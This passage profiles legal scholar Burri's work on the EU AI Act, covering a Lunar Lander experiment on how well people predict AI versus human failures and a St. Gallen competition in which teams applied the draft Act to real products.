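Burri's account of how the draft came about is better evidence. The Parliament's report on robotics already contained a code of ethical principles for researchers, and the Commission then appointed experts who published guidelines for "trustworthy" AI in 2019. Burri disclosed in a footnote that he had co-written the law section of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the engineers' organisation IEEE and one of the documents he compared with the draft.

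Burri worried that the draft regulation kept the vagueness of the ethical principles. Providers had to reduce risks until these could be "judged acceptable", but they made that judgment themselves and, in all but a few cases, also assessed their own compliance. He regarded the human oversight required by the draft as procedural, unlike the substantive human control that diplomats had discussed in Geneva. He asked whether people could sue a provider for breaching such soft duties. He later helped to test the rules in practice through a competition.

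Burri described international law as a bystander. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its five principles only in 2019, when the Commission was already preparing the policy paper behind its draft. The principles were very abstract and did not address bias specifically. UNESCO was still discussing its own text. Burri expected that a substantial treaty would be hard to achieve once legislatures had settled on their own rules, and that it could only repeat a consensus reached elsewhere.

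In 2024, the year the EU adopted the AI Act, the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. States could therefore still agree on a treaty, but it consists largely of general principles and came three years after the Commission's draft of the AI Act, much as Burri had expected.

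## Experiments on human control and a competition to test the EU AI Act

Rules on human control assume that people can tell when a machine is about to go wrong. Whether they can cannot be settled by reading treaties or judgments. Burri had already written about robots in security with the ethicist Markus Christen, but to study this question they needed experiments and colleagues who could train an AI system.

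This led to a project called Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence (MAIC), which the Swiss National Science Foundation funded under its research programme on digital transformation. According to the University of St. Gallen's *Associate Professor Burri*, the project studies control over AI through experiments. Burri and his research assistant Juliane Beck worked on it in St. Gallen. Christen, Serhiy Kandul and Markus Kneer worked on it in Zurich, and the computer scientists Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret in Geneva.

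### Guessing whether a spaceship will land

Lawyers and engineers often call for AI to be predictable enough for people to control it, but they seldom define "enough". In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing the AI with a person doing the same job. If people find the AI harder to predict than the person, they will probably also find it harder to control.

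The researchers used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. They trained a neural network to play it by trial and error. In June 2022, 119 students came to a laboratory at ETH Zurich and first played 30 rounds themselves. They landed about one time in ten, and most of them never landed.

Each student then watched recordings of 20 flights by the AI and 20 by a human operator. The recording stopped somewhere between halfway and three quarters of the way through, and the student guessed whether the ship would land safely. Correct guesses could earn money, but the students did not learn which guesses were right. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that the AI and the human succeeded equally often, in 60 percent of the flights. Some students knew who was flying and others did not. The table gives the share of correct guesses:

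| Recorded flight | AI flying | Human flying |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, student knew who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed, student knew who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful, student did not know | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed, student did not know | 57.5% | 66.2% |

The students predicted the human better in every case, by about nine percentage points overall. The gap was much the same when they did not know who was flying, so prejudice against machines cannot explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. The AI tended to leave the area between the flags and then slide the ship along the ground into it, whereas people usually steadied the ship in the middle first. This explanation is plausible, especially because the students had just spent 30 rounds trying to land the ship themselves. Testing it directly would require a second AI that flew like a human.

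On the AI's flights, the students guessed right in about 58 or 59 percent of cases. Kandul and colleagues stress that the students did better than a coin toss, but someone who guessed "success" every time would have been right in 60 percent of cases. The students' guesses were still more useful than that rule, which would miss every failure. Students who knew that the AI was flying predicted 54 percent of its failures but also wrongly expected 38 percent of its successful flights to fail. A supervisor with that record would let nearly half of the accidents happen and often interrupt a machine that was working properly.

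The students wrongly thought they had predicted the AI and the human about equally well. Those who were better at the game were no better at predicting, but they believed they were. For every ten percentage points on a student's own landing rate, the estimate of correct guesses rose by about two. This matters for the law because training is an obvious remedy for poor supervision, yet practice at a task may make supervisors more confident without making them better at spotting a machine's mistakes. However, the researchers compared students of different ability and did not test training itself.

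A supervisor who cannot predict a failure cannot step in early enough to prevent it, and it then seems unfair to hold that supervisor responsible. But the experiment measured only prediction. Participants could not take over the controls, and only a few francs were at stake. Real operators may know one system for years and see how each case turns out, which should help them predict failures. They also face failures far less often than four times in ten, which may make them less attentive. The nine-point gap therefore cannot be applied to a pilot or a soldier.

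The experiment also dates from an earlier period of AI, and its network could play only one game. People now supervise general-purpose systems that write software and carry out long tasks. The method would still work with such systems, but researchers would have to measure the percentages again.

### When the machine controls the person

The University of St. Gallen lists *Who is controlling whom?* (2023), by Christen, Burri, Kandul and Pascal Vörös, as the project's other main publication. It is an opinion paper about AI in armed conflict, policing and disaster relief, where people often have to decide under stress, with little time and incomplete information. AI could ease this burden. But because lives may depend on the decision, moral responsibility should stay with people, which is why so many call for meaningful human control.

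The four authors describe several ways of dividing control between people and machines. In one of these, the AI controls the human, reversing the usual arrangement. A simple example would be a rifle that stops its user from firing at an ambulance.

The lunar lander results give this idea some support. If people are poor at predicting a machine's mistakes, it may sometimes be safer to have the machine catch human mistakes. But a soldier would still have to predict when the rifle would prevent them from firing. Someone would also have to take responsibility if a person died because the rifle had prevented a shot.

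### A contest in applying the law

Vörös worked for the Swiss Drone and Robotics Centre, which belongs to the defence procurement agency armasuisse. The centre became Burri's partner in his next project, the University of St. Gallen Grand Challenge, in which teams competed to apply the EU's planned AI Act to real products.

Burri had wanted to organise a competition like this since the DARPA Robotics Challenge, but took years to work out how to adapt an engineering contest to law. He told Viktoriya Zakrevskaya (2023), in *University of St.Gallen Grand Challenge*, that he hoped for a report on methods, several papers and findings that the EU's legislators could use. He was personally attracted, though, by "the spirit of the event, the excitement of this new idea". Zakrevskaya was the event's executive manager, so the interview is partly publicity.

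Vörös and Boucher (2023), in *EU AI Law Under Stress Test*, and several participants described how the competition worked:

1. More than 30 teams applied. The organisers chose twelve from ten countries for their competence, credibility and diversity. Most combined lawyers with computer scientists or ethicists.
2. On 14 July 2023 the teams practised on robots at a field robotics event.
3. On 18 July firms presented four AI systems in St. Gallen. Each presentation lasted half an hour, and each team then had about 15 minutes to question the firm.
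4. The teams wrote their assessments overnight and handed them in by eight the next morning.
5. A jury read the reports and chose two finalists, the Conformity Mavericks from Spain and the LegalAIzers, a team led by Stellenbosch University in South Africa.
6. The finalists assessed one more product and had two hours to prepare a 20-minute talk.
7. The jury judged them equal and divided the prize of CHF 100,000 between them.

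The products included a system from Deutsche Telekom that blocks fraudulent calls, according to the University of St. Gallen's *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence* (2023). The start-up Swiss-Mile brought a four-wheeled robot that climbed stairs and avoided people in the university building. For the final round, Mercedes-Benz supplied an application that used ChatGPT.

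### Sorting products by risk

The teams first had to decide how risky each product was under the draft Act, which banned a few uses of AI, imposed many duties on high-risk systems and required little of the rest. A product could count as high-risk if it served a purpose on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it fell under existing safety law, such as that on medical devices or machinery.

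The second way caused the most trouble. Emmie Hine of the LegalAIzers wrote in *ER 18*, a post in the newsletter Ethical Reckoner, that her team had to search other laws to find out whether a robot was machinery or a product was a medical device for laboratory tests. She concluded that most high-risk systems would probably come under these product laws rather than the much-discussed list. Hine, Yousefi and colleagues (2023) later discussed robots in a scientific journal article, *The AI Act Grand Challenge shows how autonomous robots will be regulated*.

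Another team, Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024), published a sample of its method in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*. The team filled in a one-page card for a delivery robot, covering its purpose, benefits, possible misuse and the people it might harm, including pedestrians with reduced mobility. The team rated the robot high-risk because of the EU's machinery rules, then scored each group of duties for high-risk products from one ("not initiated") to five ("completed").

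Small differences in how a team reads the definition of a banned practice can have very large consequences for a firm, because the categories do not form a smooth scale. In the final round, the LegalAIzers considered whether an application that nudged its users towards better decisions was illegal. They decided that it was allowed, and it then counted as low-risk and was subject to hardly any duties.

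### What Swiss-Mile learned

Lorenz Wellhausen, a co-founder of Swiss-Mile, told Vörös and Boucher that the assessments had given the firm useful advice without the cost of a consultant. He mainly learned that a robot cannot meet many of the Act's requirements without suitable ways to log, record and monitor what it does. Swiss-Mile was still at an early stage and could plan for these functions when designing the robot, which is cheaper than adding them to a finished product.

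Wellhausen learned that he had to keep a log, but it was less clear how much a firm had to record. The draft required a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Dinneen, Batura and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights* that this does not specify what a developer must log, in how much detail or for how long.

Dinneen and colleagues, who also competed, were more worried about the risks some firms had not considered. One representative argued that a robot for public spaces posed no further risks because it could detect people and avoid them. The team replied that it might run over a pet or lose power in the path of an ambulance. In their experience, firms with riskier products were less aware of the risks. This impression comes from a handful of short interviews, often with engineers or sales staff. But the AI Act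 leaves much of the risk assessment to firms, so it depends on their awareness of such risks.

### How much the competition proved

The Grand Challenge came close to measuring how clear the AI Act was. About a dozen teams apparently assessed the same four products, so the organisers could have compared their answers. If the teams put a product into different risk classes, the law was probably unclear on that point. But the participants had signed confidentiality agreements, and their published remarks are too general to show how far the teams agreed. Dinneen and colleagues considered almost all the products high-risk, Hine described the four in the main round as a mixture, and Scantamburlo and colleagues classified none as prohibited.

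The jury's verdict cannot fill this gap, because there was no agreed set of correct answers. The jurors had only a few hours to read more than 40 assessments, and they probably rewarded clear and persuasive work at least as much as legal accuracy. One of the seven, Renata Jungo Brüngger, sat on the board of Mercedes-Benz, and the final was decided on a Mercedes-Benz product. The university does not say whether she stepped aside for that round.

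Dinneen and colleagues compared their task to judging a car's safety by listening to its engineers. They still concluded that assessing compliance with the Act was feasible, since all the teams had managed it in two days. That is too optimistic, because a team can finish a report without getting it right. The difficulties they reported are more convincing, because the organisers had picked expert teams, and Scantamburlo and colleagues had prepared for six months and rehearsed on a real product. If such people struggled with the wording, a small firm without a lawyer would probably struggle more.

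The EU institutions were still negotiating the final text of the law, and the teams worked with the European Parliament's version, which contained general principles for all AI systems. Burri told the University of St. Gallen that he expected some articles to be hard to apply or to leave too much discretion. The university reported that he would probably send a summary of the findings to the EU institutions, but it is unclear whether the competition influenced the law.

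Burri wrote about the event in *A Challenge for the Law and Artificial Intelligence*, a two-page article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2023). This may be the recent "Nature-paper" that the University of St. Gallen mentioned without a title when it promoted him in 2026, since it is the only article in a Nature journal on the university's list of his recent publications. *Nature Machine Intelligence* is a separate journal from *Nature*. According to the University of St. Gallen's *HSG Impact Awards 2024* (2024), the competition also won one of the university's prizes for research with a social benefit.

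### The Act after its adoption

The adopted Act kept the four levels of risk:

| Level | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people by their social behaviour | Ban, with a few exceptions for some practices |
| High | Software that selects job applicants | Duties on risk management, data, records, human oversight and security |
| Limited | Chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
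| Minimal | Spam filter | No mandatory requirements, only voluntary codes of conduct |

Classifying AI systems under the Act has remained difficult. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study in which practitioners classified AI systems using an online tool, describes applying the rules as "far from straightforward". According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the criteria are often abstract, and the Act leaves part of the assessment to the firms that provide or use a system. Burri had made much the same complaint about the draft Act in 2022.

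The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until 2030. On 26 March 2026, EU lawmakers backed a proposal to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, according to *Regulating AI* (2026), a report from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The teams in St. Gallen had spent most of their time on these rules. Switzerland has decided not to copy the Act and plans to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty instead, but a Swiss firm that sells its robots in the EU still has to comply with EU law.

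The academy was reporting on a conference held by the Law & Tech Lab at the University of St. Gallen. Burri's five colleagues there are Isabelle Wildhaber, Miriam Buiten, Melinda Lohmann, Monika Simmler and Mariana Valente. Their subjects range from self-driving cars to police use of facial recognition. Valente also sat on the Grand Challenge jury.

Burri, who had organised a competition to make regulation work, has since questioned whether regulation is the right approach to AI. In a 2026 editorial for the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, he and Elsa Clara Massoc challenged readers to see AI as a moral taboo instead of a matter of regulation or a race to be won, according to the journal's publisher, Lexxion (2026). A taboo rules something out without weighing its harms and benefits, whereas the AI Act prohibits only a few practices in this way.
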